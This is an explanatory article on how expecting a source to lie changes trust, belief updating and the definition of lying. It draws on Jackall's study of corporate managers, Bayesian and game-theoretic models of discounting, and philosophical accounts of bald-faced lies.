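# Effects of expecting a source to be dishonest on trust and deception

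## What it means to expect a source to be dishonest

People often take information from sources they expect to lie, exaggerate or make mistakes. Buyers listen to salesmen, employers read reference letters, voters hear campaign claims, and people use AI chatbots that come with a warning about errors. This expectation changes how much weight listeners give to what they hear, and it can change what speakers say. It also raises a moral problem, because lying can seem to do little harm when nobody believes the speaker.

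The sociologist Robert Jackall recorded a version of this problem in *Moral Mazes* (1988), his study of corporate managers in the United States. In an interview (Laroche and Jackall, 2006), he said his main field sites were a chemical company, a textile firm and a public relations firm. He studied the managers' "moral rules-in-use", the rules they follow from day to day, whatever the company's code of ethics says. One executive told him that they lied all the time, and then asked, "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?"

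Three questions sit inside that remark, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

If a buyer already assumes that every seller will praise the goods, the praise may not change the buyer's opinion. Zack M. Davis, in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on the theory of signals, quotes Jackall's executive and asks whether a false signal still deceives once its receivers have "priced in" the falsehoods. But receivers may discount too little and still be misled, or discount everything and reject true statements along with false ones.

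An audience's disbelief can affect what speakers say. An executive who thinks that nobody believes the sales forecast has less reason to make it accurate, and an honest colleague may find that people now take a modest forecast as an admission of trouble. Disbelief is only one influence on speakers, however. Jenkins and Delbridge, whose study of lying in call-centre work opens with the executive's question, found that employees gained recognition and status from their skill at deception, which gave them a reason to lie that came from inside the organisation.

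The executive asks whether the speakers wrong anyone, and he seems to hope they don't. Sherwood argues in *A Lie Is a Lie* that lying in business negotiations is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, and no less wrong than lying anywhere else. The effect on belief cannot settle the question alone. A poker player who bluffs the whole table misleads everyone without wronging them, and a witness who lies under oath does something wrong even if the court disbelieves him and nobody is misled.

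### Sources, channels and audiences

A source is the person, institution or system whose statements an audience receives. A channel is a practice or medium through which many speakers address an audience, such as sales talk, reference letters or chatbot answers. The audience is whoever receives the statements, including people the speaker did not mean to address.

The distinction between source and channel matters because people often distrust a channel first and distrust the individual speaker only because of it. A chemical manager told Jackall about a party at which an older woman was alarmed by a newspaper story about a chemical plant leaking into the local drinking water. The manager asked to see the article and pointed out that, according to the article, the environmental regulator was monitoring the wells and the company was already dealing with the seepage. She asked who he worked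 for. When he said a large chemical firm, she burst out laughing and asked whether he expected her to believe him. By his account, he had only repeated what was printed in her own newspaper, which she could have checked in a minute, but she dismissed him because of what she knew about the industry's spokesmen.

Used-car sales are the standard example of a distrusted channel. Some of the cars have damage that a buyer cannot see. Dealers say that a car is sound whether or not it is damaged, and most buyers know this. The claim therefore does not help a buyer tell sound cars from damaged ones.

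A professor who writes a reference letter for a former student loses nothing by adding some praise, and the student gains by it, so referees inflate their letters until "excellent" describes an ordinary candidate. Readers know this and take the praise as weaker than it sounds. Jackall reproduces a glossary for similar language in staff appraisals, in which "exceptionally well qualified" probably means that the person has made no major blunders so far, and "slightly below average" means stupid. A referee who inflates shifts a whole scale, usually by a little, and may half believe the result, whereas a car dealer who lies hides a fact that has a yes-or-no answer.

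### Dishonesty, bias and error

A working definition of a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, though philosophers dispute whether the speaker must also intend to deceive. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief, usually intentionally. A dealer who has seen a car's bent frame and tells a buyer the car is sound is lying, and if she believes him, he also deceives her. He could deceive her without lying by telling her truthfully that the car passed its last inspection but not that it crashed afterwards. Dishonesty covers both lying and deception, and it is the reason for distrust that Jackall's executive had in mind.

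Readers can also have reason to doubt an honest source, because it may be biased or mistaken. A referee who has taught a student for five years may sincerely think her better than she is. The letter then contains no lie, but the reader has good reason to discount its praise because the referee's judgement is biased in a known direction. A mechanic who checks a car with a faulty gauge and wrongly reports that the frame is straight is neither dishonest nor biased. He has made an error, and the same gauge may lead him to report nonexistent damage in the next car.

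In all of these cases the listener should hesitate to take the statement at face value. What she should do next depends on the ground:

- Against error, a second opinion helps, provided that the second mechanic does not use the same gauge.
- Against bias, a reader who knows which way the referee leans, and roughly how far, can correct for it. A second letter from another admirer of the student adds little.
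- Dishonesty is harder, because a dishonest speaker responds to the precautions. If buyers start to ask for inspection reports, a dishonest dealer finds an inspector who will write a convenient one. The gauge does not get worse because customers have begun to double-check.

Listeners often do not know which reason for distrust they are acting on. The woman at the party may have laughed because she thought the manager was lying, or because she thought years in the industry had shaped what he was able to see.

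People who call chatbots unreliable usually mean that they make mistakes, such as giving a wrong date or citing an article that does not exist, in the same fluent prose as a correct answer. Companies likewise warn of mistakes rather than lies in the notices under the chat window. Bias is another common complaint, for instance that a system's answers lean to one political side or that it tends to agree with whatever the user has just said. Dishonesty in the strict sense is a more contested charge, because a lie requires a speaker who believes the statement is false, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything. The company that sells the system is a separate source, and its staff can lie in the ordinary way, for example by knowingly overstating the system's accuracy in an advertisement.

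### Suspicion, shared distrust and common knowledge

"Everyone knows" can describe quite different situations, and the car lot shows how much turns on which of them holds.

Suppose first that only one buyer is suspicious, because her brother once repaired cars for this dealer. The other customers believe what the dealer tells them. Her suspicion leads her to offer less or leave, which protects only her. The dealer has no reason to change anything.

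Suppose instead that nearly all the buyers are privately suspicious. This is shared distrust, the state in which most of an audience expects a channel's speakers to be dishonest or unreliable. Each buyer may still think she is more cynical than the rest, and the dealer may still think his patter works. If he does, he is trying to deceive people, even though he mostly fails. An honest dealer may assume that customers believe him when he calls a car sound, and so offer no proof. He then can't get a sound car's price for his sound cars, and he doesn't know why.

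Dishonesty is common knowledge when everyone knows that dealers call damaged cars sound, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. An honest dealer then understands that buyers won't buy the car on his word alone, so he has a reason to offer an independent inspection or a guarantee. A buyer can also ask for one without seeming to accuse him personally. A dishonest dealer probably still says "sound" too, since leaving it out would look like a confession.

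When reference letters are commonly known to be inflated, an honest letter can mislead. Among referees and readers who all know the inflated scale, "excellent" conveys "good". A referee from a country where letters are more restrained may write "good", mean it as praise, and ruin the candidate's chances. He has told the truth, but his reader forms a false belief by wrongly assuming that he knew the scale too.

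Jackall's managers claimed something close to common knowledge among themselves. On his account, they mostly did not use euphemisms to deceive one another. Experienced managers could read between the lines, and they did not hold each other to their words because everybody understood that the words might be revised when circumstances changed. But Jackall also reports exceptions. A manager at the textile firm, whose superiors had fired him in somewhat indirect language, did not realise it until the following day. A highly placed staff member, who could describe the game in detail and counted himself part of the system, said that he still got "faked out all the time". These few stories, from fieldwork in the early 1980s, cannot show how often insiders misread each other, but they do show that an insider who knows the practice well can still miss a particular instance of it.

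The claim weakens further outside the firm. A very high-ranking official of the textile company told Jackall that the industry had never caused the slightest problem in any worker's breathing. His fellow executives may have known how to interpret this, but a mill worker deciding whether to worry about cotton dust did not share that understanding, and neither did a newspaper reader. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful Than One Might Initially Think*, an essay on the ethics of honesty, cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that people often say "everybody knows" to suggest a consensus that does not exist, or to silence someone who is trying to inform those who do not know. When a speaker offers "everyone knows" as an excuse, it is therefore worth checking which people actually know.

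Even with real common knowledge about a channel, a listener may not know which statements are false. A reader's comment under *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* gives an example. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west, and she meets a witness who knows where it is. Two thirds of witnesses want to help her and one third want to hinder her, and all of this is common knowledge. The object is to the north, but this witness is hostile and says "south".

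If helpful witnesses tell the truth and hostile ones point in exactly the wrong direction, the seeker should give south a probability of 2/3, the share of witnesses who are honest, and north a probability of 1/3. Both are up from 1/4, so she gives the true location, north, more credence than she did before she asked. She still walks south, directly away from the object. She reasoned correctly and knew that some witnesses lie, but the lie misled her as the witness intended. "Everyone knows that we're lying" may mean that everyone knows some speakers lie, or that everyone knows this statement is false. Only the second kind of knowledge would have kept her from walking south.

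### Predictive and normative expectations

The word "expect" is ambiguous. A predictive expectation is a belief about what someone will do, while a normative expectation is a belief about what they are obliged to do. People can hold a normative expectation even when they believe it will not be met.

A parent asks their sixteen-year-old daughter where she was on Saturday night. The parent has heard about the party and is fairly sure she will say she was studying at a friend's house. When she does, the parent is not surprised but is angry, or at least disappointed. The anger makes sense only if the parent still believes she owed a true answer. If she had admitted going to the party, the parent might have been astonished, but would still have thought she owed the truth.

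In poker, the same prediction leads to a different reaction. A player who expects an opponent to bluff has no complaint when it happens, because players don't owe each other the truth about their cards. The two kinds of expectation can also differ when a player predicts honesty. Someone playing against a nervous beginner may predict that every large bet reflects a strong hand, without thinking that the beginner has a duty to bet that way.

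Jackall's executive moves from one kind of expectation to the other. When he says that everyone knows about the lying, he shows only that people predict it. To conclude that the lies do not count as lies, or do not matter, he must also show that the audience no longer regards the truth as owed to it. That might be so among colleagues who have tacitly agreed not to take each other at their word, but the case of the parent shows that someone can predict lies and still feel owed the truth. A used-car buyer who expects lies may be in the poker player's position or the parent's, and an observer could not tell which from her low expectations alone.

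The same distinction separates reliance from trust. Reliance is acting or judging on the assumption that a source is right, whether or not one trusts it. A buyer may rely on a dealer's written guarantee only because she could sue him if it proved false. Trust is reliance plus the belief that the source owes or will show good faith, though philosophers disagree about exactly what trust adds to reliance. A hiring committee that habitually marks down every reference letter still relies on the letters as adjusted. It does not trust the referees to be frank, though its members may still think the referees owe them honesty.

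## What a listener can learn from a source expected to lie

A hiring committee that discounts every reference letter must decide how much to discount them. If it discounts them too little, it hires weaker candidates than it thinks, and if it ignores them, it loses whatever the referees knew. The correct discount can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence.

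The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 70% is the same as odds of 70 to 30. When someone hears a statement:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would make it if it were false. A ratio above 1 raises the listener's confidence in the statement, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

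### Bayes' rule at the car lot

Suppose a town's dealers have 100 cars for sale, 70 of them sound and 30 with hidden damage. The dealers call all 70 sound cars sound. They also call 20 of the damaged cars sound and admit the damage in the other 10. A buyer picks a car at random, and the dealer says it is sound.

If 70 of 100 cars are sound and a dealer calls one of them sound, a buyer who trusts dealers completely will be certain that it is. If she instead knows that dealers say this of every sound car and of two in three damaged ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Her odds that the car is sound then rise from 70:30 to 105:30, a probability of about 78%. Counting the cars gives the same answer, because dealers call 90 of them sound and 70 of those are.

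Her gain of eight points comes entirely from the ten cars whose damage the dealers admit. If the dealers called those ten sound too, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and she would stay at 70%.

Trusting dealers completely and ignoring them are both mistakes that cost buyers money. If a sound car is worth $10,000 and a damaged one $4,000, the cars that dealers call sound are worth $8,667 on average. A trusting buyer who pays $10,000 loses $1,333 on an average purchase. A buyer who ignores the dealers offers at most $8,200, the average value of all the cars in town, and may miss out on a car that was worth more to her.

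A car dealer who always said the opposite of the truth about whether a car was damaged would be as informative as an honest one, because a buyer who knew this could simply reverse whatever he said. How often a source lies is therefore a poor measure of how much a listener can learn from it.

| What dealers do | Likelihood ratio of "sound" | Informed buyer's probability that the car is sound |
|---|---|---|
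| Always tell the truth | Infinite | 100% |
| Call 20 of the 30 damaged cars sound | 1.5 | 78% |
| Call every car sound | 1 | 70% |
| Always say the opposite of the truth | 0 | 0% |

The right conclusion also depends on how many of the cars are damaged. In a town with 30 sound cars and 70 damaged ones, where dealers lie about the same two thirds of the damaged ones, the likelihood ratio is still 1.5. But a dealer's assurance raises the probability that a car is sound only from 30% to 39%, so the buyer should still think the car is probably damaged.

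### When the listener is unsure of the source

Buyers rarely have such figures, so they have to rely partly on their opinion of the dealer to judge what he says, even though that opinion depends partly on what he says. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model of this problem in 2003. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes and tests it. In the model, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random, as if by tossing a coin.

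Suppose a buyer asks a stranger whether a dealer will hold a half-price sale tomorrow, and the stranger says yes. Before asking, she thought the chance of a sale was 10%. She also thinks the stranger is equally likely to be reliable or to be answering at random. If there will be a sale, the stranger has a 75% chance of saying yes, the average of 100% for a reliable stranger and 50% for a random one. If there won't be, the chance is 25%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises her estimate of the chance of a sale from 10% to 25%.

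But the stranger's answer lowers her confidence that he is reliable from 50% to 17%, because she expected a reliable stranger to say yes only 10% of the time and one who answers at random to say yes 50% of the time. If she had thought the sale 90% likely, the same answer would have raised that confidence to 64%. Hearing an implausible claim can therefore make a listener believe it somewhat more but trust the speaker less.

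People revise their opinions in roughly this way. Collins and colleagues gave participants expected and unexpected medical claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. For some participants the speaker was a clinical nurse specialist, for others a drug addict. Participants adjusted their view of the source's reliability according to how expected its claim was, and gave the claim more or less weight depending on the source. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also report experimental support for Bovens and Hartmann's model.

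Two messages with the same likelihood ratio can deserve quite different reactions if the listener doubts the source. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) compares a text from a family member asking for money with the same text from an acquaintance. Each text might be ten times as likely if the sender is in need as if not. But suppose that a scammer, who always asks for money, has one phone in a hundred, and that otherwise the probability of a request is 8% for the family member and 0.8% for the acquaintance. The chance that the text is a scam is then about 11% for the family member and 56% for the acquaintance. The acquaintance's text is more suspicious because a genuine request from an acquaintance is less likely.

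### How a mistaken view can confirm itself

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source does no worse than chance. The philosopher Erik Olsson developed a model that also allows for a source that is wrong more often than right, so a listener can treat what it says as evidence for the opposite. For example, when a dealer recommends one car over another, a buyer might take this as evidence that the other car is better.

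In the version that von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, used for their simulations, a listener has a degree of belief in a claim, P, and a degree of trust in the source, T, which is her estimate of how often the source is right. When the source asserts the claim, she first revises her belief:

new P = T × P / (T × P + (1 − T) × (1 − P))

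The listener then raises her trust in the source if the assertion agrees with what she already believed, and lowers it if it disagrees.

For example, a buyer might have no opinion about whether a car is sound, so that P is 50%, and think the dealer is right two times in three. In fact he always lies, and he tells her twice that the damaged car is sound. His first claim raises her belief that it is sound to 67%. His second agrees with what she now thinks likely, so it raises her belief to 80% and her trust in him from 67% to 70%. More such lies will raise her trust further.

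Distrust can also reinforce itself. Suppose another buyer starts with the same trust in an honest mechanic, but gives his claim about a car only a 5% chance of being true. When he first makes the claim, her belief rises to 9.5%, but her trust falls from 67% to 52%. When he repeats it after a second inspection, her belief rises to 10.4% and her trust falls to 43%. She now thinks he is wrong more often than right, so a third report lowers her belief to 8.1%. A fourth lowers it to 4.9%, slightly below where it started, even though he told the truth every time.

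This buyer reasons imperfectly because at each step she treats her belief and her trust as unrelated, although the earlier reports shaped both. If she had kept a record of all four reports and used them all together to update her original opinions, she would have reached about 21%. But few people keep such records, and her shortcut is natural.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow's *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (2018) compared simulated listeners who revised their trust in a source after each report with listeners who never revised it. According to a summary by von Sydow and colleagues, the two groups ended up about equally accurate, and neither coped with a source that was usually wrong.

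In the 2019 simulations, 50 such listeners formed a network and could pass on their opinions once they were confident enough. The claim was true, and in one set of runs the evidence on it was right about two-thirds of the time. Listeners who revised their trust learned faster at first, but those with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs the revisers split into camps with opposite beliefs, even though none of them wanted to believe either side. Each camp took the other's reports as evidence for its own view.

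A source can make the problem worse by judging other sources. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes a learner who evaluates testimony partly by whether a favoured source promotes or attacks it. After repeated learning, the learner can come to find only that source's supporters credible.

The loop breaks if the listener can check outcomes. Doctors can compare pregnancy test results with what happens later, and so count how often the test is right without relying on their own guesses. A buyer can similarly check a dealer's claims if a mechanic takes apart the cars the dealer has sold, but she can't check claims whose truth she never discovers.

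### Speakers who expect a discount

So far the speakers have kept to fixed habits. But a dealer who knows that buyers discount his word may change what he says, and buyers may then change how much they discount it. Economists look for an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what economists now call cheap talk, in which a speaker can say anything without penalty or commitment. The speaker knows a fact, such as the quality of a car, and the listener must act on what the speaker says. If their interests differ somewhat, the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The listener can learn more when their interests are closer.

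Suppose cars vary in quality from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and each dealer wants buyers to rate his car ten points too high but no higher, perhaps because badly disappointed customers come back to complain. If buyers believed exact figures, a dealer with a car of quality 50 would say 60. Buyers would learn to subtract ten, so he would say 70. Since there is no penalty for naming a higher number, the claims and the discounts would keep growing.

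Two vague grades can work where exact figures fail. If dealers call cars below 30 "fair" and the rest "good", buyers estimate the quality at 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A dealer whose car is worth 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is halfway between the two, so he has no preference between the grades. Dealers with worse cars prefer "fair" and dealers with better ones prefer "good", so nobody gains by using the wrong word. If the dealers wanted to inflate ratings by only five points, three grades could work. If they wanted to inflate them by 25 points or more, buyers would learn nothing from any set of grades.

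Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, points out that relabeling the messages in any cheap-talk equilibrium does not change the information they carry. If all dealers switched to calling the better cars "fair" and the worse ones "good", and buyers knew it, every statement would be false in the ordinary sense of the words, but buyers would learn exactly what they learned before. Cheap talk also always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which speakers say the same thing whatever the facts, as when dealers call every car "sound", and listeners ignore it.

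### The inflated reference letter

If words are interchangeable, it is hard to see why referees exaggerate upwards instead of settling on some other code. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, explains this by assuming that lying has drawbacks for the speaker that grow with the size of the lie, such as the risk of a penalty, the work of faking evidence or a dislike of lying. Speakers in his model nearly always claim more than the truth, and listeners allow for it.

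Suppose referees rate students out of ten and readers subtract two points from every rating. If a referee honestly writes 7 for a student who deserves a 7, readers will think she is a 5. To give them an accurate impression, he must write 9, whether or not one still calls that a lie. Kartik makes the more general point that listeners place an honest speaker below his true level because they expect inflation.

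In a simple version of the model, each referee wants readers to rate his student b points above her true level. His loss is the square of the gap between the rating she gets and the rating he wants, plus k times the square of his exaggeration, where k measures how much he minds lying. If the scale has no upper limit, referees settle on exaggerating by b/k points. For example, they exaggerate by two points if b is 1 and k is one half.

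The referee whose student deserves a 7 could make readers think she is an 8 by writing 10 instead of 9. But this would raise his cost of lying from 2 to 4.5, and the better rating is worth only 1 to him, so he writes 9. His readers conclude that she is a 7, as they would if every referee wrote the truth and every reader believed it. He bears the cost of lying and gains nothing, but he would harm his student if he alone stopped.

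Real scales have a maximum, so some information is lost. If scores are inflated by two points, a student who deserves an 8 gets a 10. Students who deserve a 9 or a 10 also get a 10, because the scale goes no higher, so readers cannot tell the three apart. In Kartik's model too, speakers with low values reveal them exactly, while those with high values bunch together at the top. As the disincentive to lie grows, speakers come closer to telling the truth. As it shrinks towards zero, exaggeration becomes extreme and more speakers bunch at the top.

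### When some listeners are naive

Speakers may exaggerate even when lying carries no penalty, provided that some listeners believe them. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study a speaker who faces a mixed audience, such as a stock analyst whose recommendations reach both professionals and trusting private investors. The professionals know how much he exaggerates and infer the truth, while the naive investors believe him and are deceived.

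Naive listeners keep the source from exaggerating without limit, because if he exaggerates too much, their estimates move further than he wants. Suppose he wants the average estimate of a share's value to be one point too high, and half the audience is naive while the other half correctly subtracts the exaggeration. He then inflates by two points, which makes the naive half's estimates two points too high and leaves the other half's correct. If only a quarter of the audience is naive, he inflates by four points to get the same average. Each naive listener is then misled by four points instead of two, because there are fewer of them to move the average.

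Wary listeners can benefit from the presence of naive ones. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, found an equilibrium in which the speaker exaggerates because the listener might be naive. This biases the decision, but the speaker also conveys more precise information than when every listener is strategic. A naive listener might overreact to an exaggerated message, which gives the speaker a reason to match the message to the facts.

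Kartik and colleagues argue that if all investors allowed for an analyst's bias, a bank would have its own reasons to separate its research from its investment-banking business, because the conflict of interest would only make its research less credible. When some investors are naive, the bank can profit from deceiving them and may not separate the two unless a regulator requires it. They conclude that requiring the separation would protect the naive investors and leave the others no worse off, since the others could already interpret the recommendations correctly.

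### What listeners need to know

The correct discounts in these examples depend on knowledge that a listener may not have. The buyer reached 78% because she knew that dealers lie about 20 of the 30 damaged cars. If she had thought they lie about only ten, she would have reached about 88% and paid too much. Similarly, the reader of a reference letter needs to know how much that particular referee inflates scores. If half of all referees add one point and the other half add three, a 9 may stand for an 8 or a 6. A reader who subtracts two from every score will be right on average but will rate each student one point too high or too low.

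Higher costs of lying can reduce this confusion. *Truth and Deception* (2026), which extends Kartik's approach, describes settings where the speaker's gain adds noise to the message. A cost of lying reduces that noise, so both speaker and listener may prefer to have one.

Listeners also have to apply the discount they know to be right, and the models assume that sophisticated listeners do. In experiments, both speakers and listeners depart systematically from the theory. According to the survey of earlier work in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), human speakers reveal more than predicted, while listeners may give biased messages too much weight or discount them too heavily.

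## Whether an expected falsehood is still a lie or a deception

It is not always obvious that a speaker has lied to or deceived a listener who expects a falsehood. A referee writing a student's reference might rate her 9 when he thinks she deserves a 7, knowing that his readers subtract two. He has written a number he thinks is wrong, but his readers form an accurate opinion of her. A car dealer might tell a buyer that a damaged car is in good condition. If she ignores everything dealers say, her opinion of the car doesn't change. Lying and deception need separate treatment because only deception requires an effect on the listener.

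### The traditional definition of lying

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), philosophers most widely accept the following definition: to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that this person believe it to be true. It has four conditions:

- The speaker must make a statement, in words or in some other conventional sign such as a nod. A dealer who paints over rust may deceive a buyer, but he doesn't lie.
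- The speaker must believe that the statement is false. It may still turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he believes the man is elsewhere. The comrade happens to be there. The prisoner lied, even though what he said was true.
- The speaker must address the person he wants to mislead. Two criminals who mention a false meeting time on the phone, because they know the FBI is listening, do not lie to the agents. An advertiser can lie to the public, because the public is his addressee.
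- The speaker must intend the addressee to believe the statement.

Shared distrust does not affect the first three conditions. If a dealer tells a buyer that a car is sound when he knows it is damaged, he makes a false statement to her whatever she expects of him. But what he can intend may depend on what he thinks she will believe.

A statement can be a lie even if the listener doesn't believe it. If a girl tells her friend that she has no homework, hoping to convince her, she lies even if the friend sees through it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds it odd that lying should depend on "the persuasiveness of the speaker or the credulity of the listener". So a dealer's lie to a buyer is still a lie if the buyer privately suspects it, but the case is harder to judge if the dealer knows about the suspicion.

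### Whether a speaker can intend a belief he does not expect

The philosopher Don Fallis holds that nobody can intend to do something they do not expect to succeed at. If he is right, a dealer who is sure that nobody will believe him cannot intend to be believed, so he cannot lie on the traditional definition. This would support Jackall's executive, who questioned whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows about it.

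As it stands, the principle looks too strong. A footballer who shoots from the halfway line expects to miss, but he intends to score. A fraudster who sends ten thousand emails expects almost all of them to fail, but he intends each reader to believe the email. Certainty of failure more plausibly rules out an intention. A man who knows that a door is welded shut can't push it in order to open it. If he pushes, he has some other aim, such as showing a friend that it won't move.

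A dealer who is certain that the buyer won't believe him likewise needs some other reason to call the car "sound", and he often has one. He may say it because leaving it out would look like a confession. He is then trying to keep the buyer from becoming less confident in the car, not to make her more confident. The traditional definition does not count this as an intention to lie, although it is hardly innocent.

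Some philosophers keep the fourth condition but change what the liar must want the listener to believe. Suppose a crime boss tells a henchman, whom he secretly believes to be a police informant, that there are no informants in his organisation. The boss can't expect an informant to believe this, but he wants the man to think that the boss believes it. Under the traditional wording this is not a lie, so Bernard Williams and others require only an intention to mislead the listener about the speaker's own beliefs.

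Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, describes a speaker who, for fun, claims to be a lighthouse keeper while talking to someone who is sceptical about everything he says. He knows he won't be convincing, yet it is natural to say that he decided to lie. Barber points out that the speaker still has some intention to deceive, since he falsely presents himself as trying to persuade. But Barber's own definition doesn't require this intention, because it counts saying anything one knows to be untrue as lying.

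Common knowledge of the distrust may rule out even these smaller deceptions. If the buyer knows that the dealer knows she disbelieves him, his saying "sound" won't convince her that he believes it, or even that he is trying to persuade her. Under a definition of lying that requires an intention to deceive, he is then not lying unless he is trying to hide something else from her.

### Bald-faced lies

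A bald-faced lie is a falsehood told when speaker and listener both know that the listener won't believe it. Later writers often return to two examples from Thomas Carson, in which the speaker says something false without trying to convince anyone. In one, a student who cheated in an exam tells the dean that he didn't, knowing that the dean knows the truth but punishes only those who confess. In the other, a witness gives false testimony because he fears a violent defendant, although the evidence is so strong that he does not expect anyone in court to believe him.

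Most people would probably say that the student lied. Sobel cites an experiment by the linguists Coleman and Kay that supports this view. They wrote eight stories to cover every combination of three features: whether the statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. Each feature made people more likely to call the statement a lie. But the four statements people most often called lies were the four that the speaker believed were false, and by design, two of these involved no intention to deceive.

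If the student did lie, something other than an intention to deceive must distinguish him from an actor or a comedian. Carson says that a liar warrants the truth of what he says, meaning that he explicitly or implicitly guarantees it. But when two cynical negotiators routinely misstate the highest price they would pay or the lowest they would accept, and each knows that the other knows this, Carson thinks that they guarantee nothing and so do not lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that by the same reasoning the student did not lie either, since he also knows that his listener knows he is not telling the truth. Carson had objected to a rival definition because it implied that a notorious liar cannot lie to people he knows distrust him, and his own definition seems to have the same result.

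Roy Sorensen avoided this problem in 2007 by defining lying as asserting what one does not believe. To count as an assertion, a statement needs only "narrow plausibility", meaning that someone who heard only that statement might believe it. For example, a woman telephones a maestro and can hear a piano, but the servant who answers says that he is just dusting the keys. On Sorensen's view, the servant is lying even though she can hear that his statement is false. A dealer's "sound" clearly counts as an assertion, because a stranger to the trade might well believe it. Critics reply that Sorensen never fully explains what an assertion is, and they doubt that a statement counts as one if it cannot affect anyone's beliefs.

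Fallis proposed in 2009 that people lie when they say what they believe to be false while they think a norm against doing so is in force. This definition wrongly counted some ironic statements as lies. When Shakespeare's Mark Antony calls Brutus an honourable man, he believes the opposite and wants the crowd to see that, but the norm is still in force. Fallis therefore added that a liar must intend to communicate the false thing itself. He thinks a guilty man who denies his crime despite overwhelming evidence does intend this, because he wants the denial to be understood and accepted for the purposes of the conversation.

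For Andreas Stokke, to assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground, the set of things that people in a conversation agree to take for granted. On this view, the student is proposing that he and the dean carry on as if he had not cheated. This describes the scene well, but people can also take a falsehood for granted as a shared pretence. Two party guests may refer to "the man drinking a martini" when both know he is drinking something else, because the phrase identifies him. If common ground includes pretences like this, a person can add to it without asserting anything.

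Jackall's executive is lying on Sorensen's view, however cynical his audience has become, but on Carson's view he is lying only if his words still carry a guarantee of truth. A signed statement to investors plausibly carries that guarantee, whatever they think of the company, while a boast to a colleague over lunch plausibly does not.

Jennifer Lackey tries to preserve the link between lying and deception by broadening what counts as deceptive. She says a liar must intend to be deceptive, but that concealing information is enough. By this standard, a dealer who calls a damaged car sound is lying even if nobody believes him, because he is concealing what he knows about the frame. Her account fits the student who denies cheating less well, since the dean already knows he cheated and lacks only the confession. Fallis denies that bald-faced lies are deceptive. Leaving people ignorant also differs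 from misleading them. Someone who hides a page of the newspaper keeps a reader from learning about an earthquake, but doesn't give him a false belief about it.

Hazlett, in *Truthfulness without Truth*, says instead that bald-faced lies are only mock lies. He compares telling one to hitting a politician with a foam baseball bat. The blow does no bodily harm, but it insults the politician by suggesting that he or she could be hurt that way. A bald-faced lie similarly insults listeners by suggesting that they could be fooled.

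This fits the servant at the piano but is less convincing for the witness, whose testimony goes on the record and could lead to a perjury charge. Hazlett, who holds that words forced out of someone at sword-point are not assertions, might reply that the witness also speaks under threat. The student has no such excuse, and his denial is not playful. Giving up the fourth condition seems easier than saying that he did not lie to the dean.

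### Falsehoods that nobody offers as true

Even without the fourth condition, not every untrue sentence is a lie. A servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", and the visitor understands that she does not want to see him. Both know the custom, and the servant believes the visitor knows it, so he has told him something true in a kind of code. If the servant thinks the visitor will take the words literally, and wants him to, he is lying.

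A husband who tells his wife that an ugly dress suits her wants her to believe him, so he is telling a white lie rather than using a code. A novelist, by contrast, does not normally want readers to believe the events took place. If she did, and presented an invented story as a thinly disguised true one, she would be lying under the traditional definition, although philosophers who think every lie is an assertion would disagree.

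A referee who rates a 7 student as a 9 resembles the servant, because he wants his readers to conclude that the student is a 7, and they do. Buyers also discount a dealer's claim that a car is "sound", but the word doesn't work as a code, because dealers use it for both sound and damaged cars. A buyer can't tell from it which kind she is being offered, so she can only adjust her estimate of the odds that the car is sound.

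### Listeners who expect the opposite

Some distrustful listeners go further and believe the reverse of what they hear. In an old joke, two travellers, Trofim and Pavel, are on a train from Moscow. Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel says Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, because he thinks Pavel said Pinsk to make him believe Minsk, when he knows that Pavel really is going to Pinsk.

Trofim suspects a double bluff, in which a speaker tells the truth hoping that a distrustful listener will conclude the opposite. He may be right about Pavel's motive, but "liar" is the wrong word for Pavel, who believes what he says. If the trick had worked, Pavel would have deceived Trofim without lying.

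Augustine discussed a speaker who tells a distrustful hearer a falsehood so that the hearer will believe the truth. A man knows that robbers are waiting on a road and wants to keep his neighbour off it. The neighbour never believes him, so the man says that the road is safe, and the neighbour concludes that it is dangerous and stays at home. On the traditional definition this is not a lie, because the man does not intend his neighbour to believe that the road is safe. Sobel would call it a lie, though one that deceives nobody, because he defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whatever the speaker's purpose.

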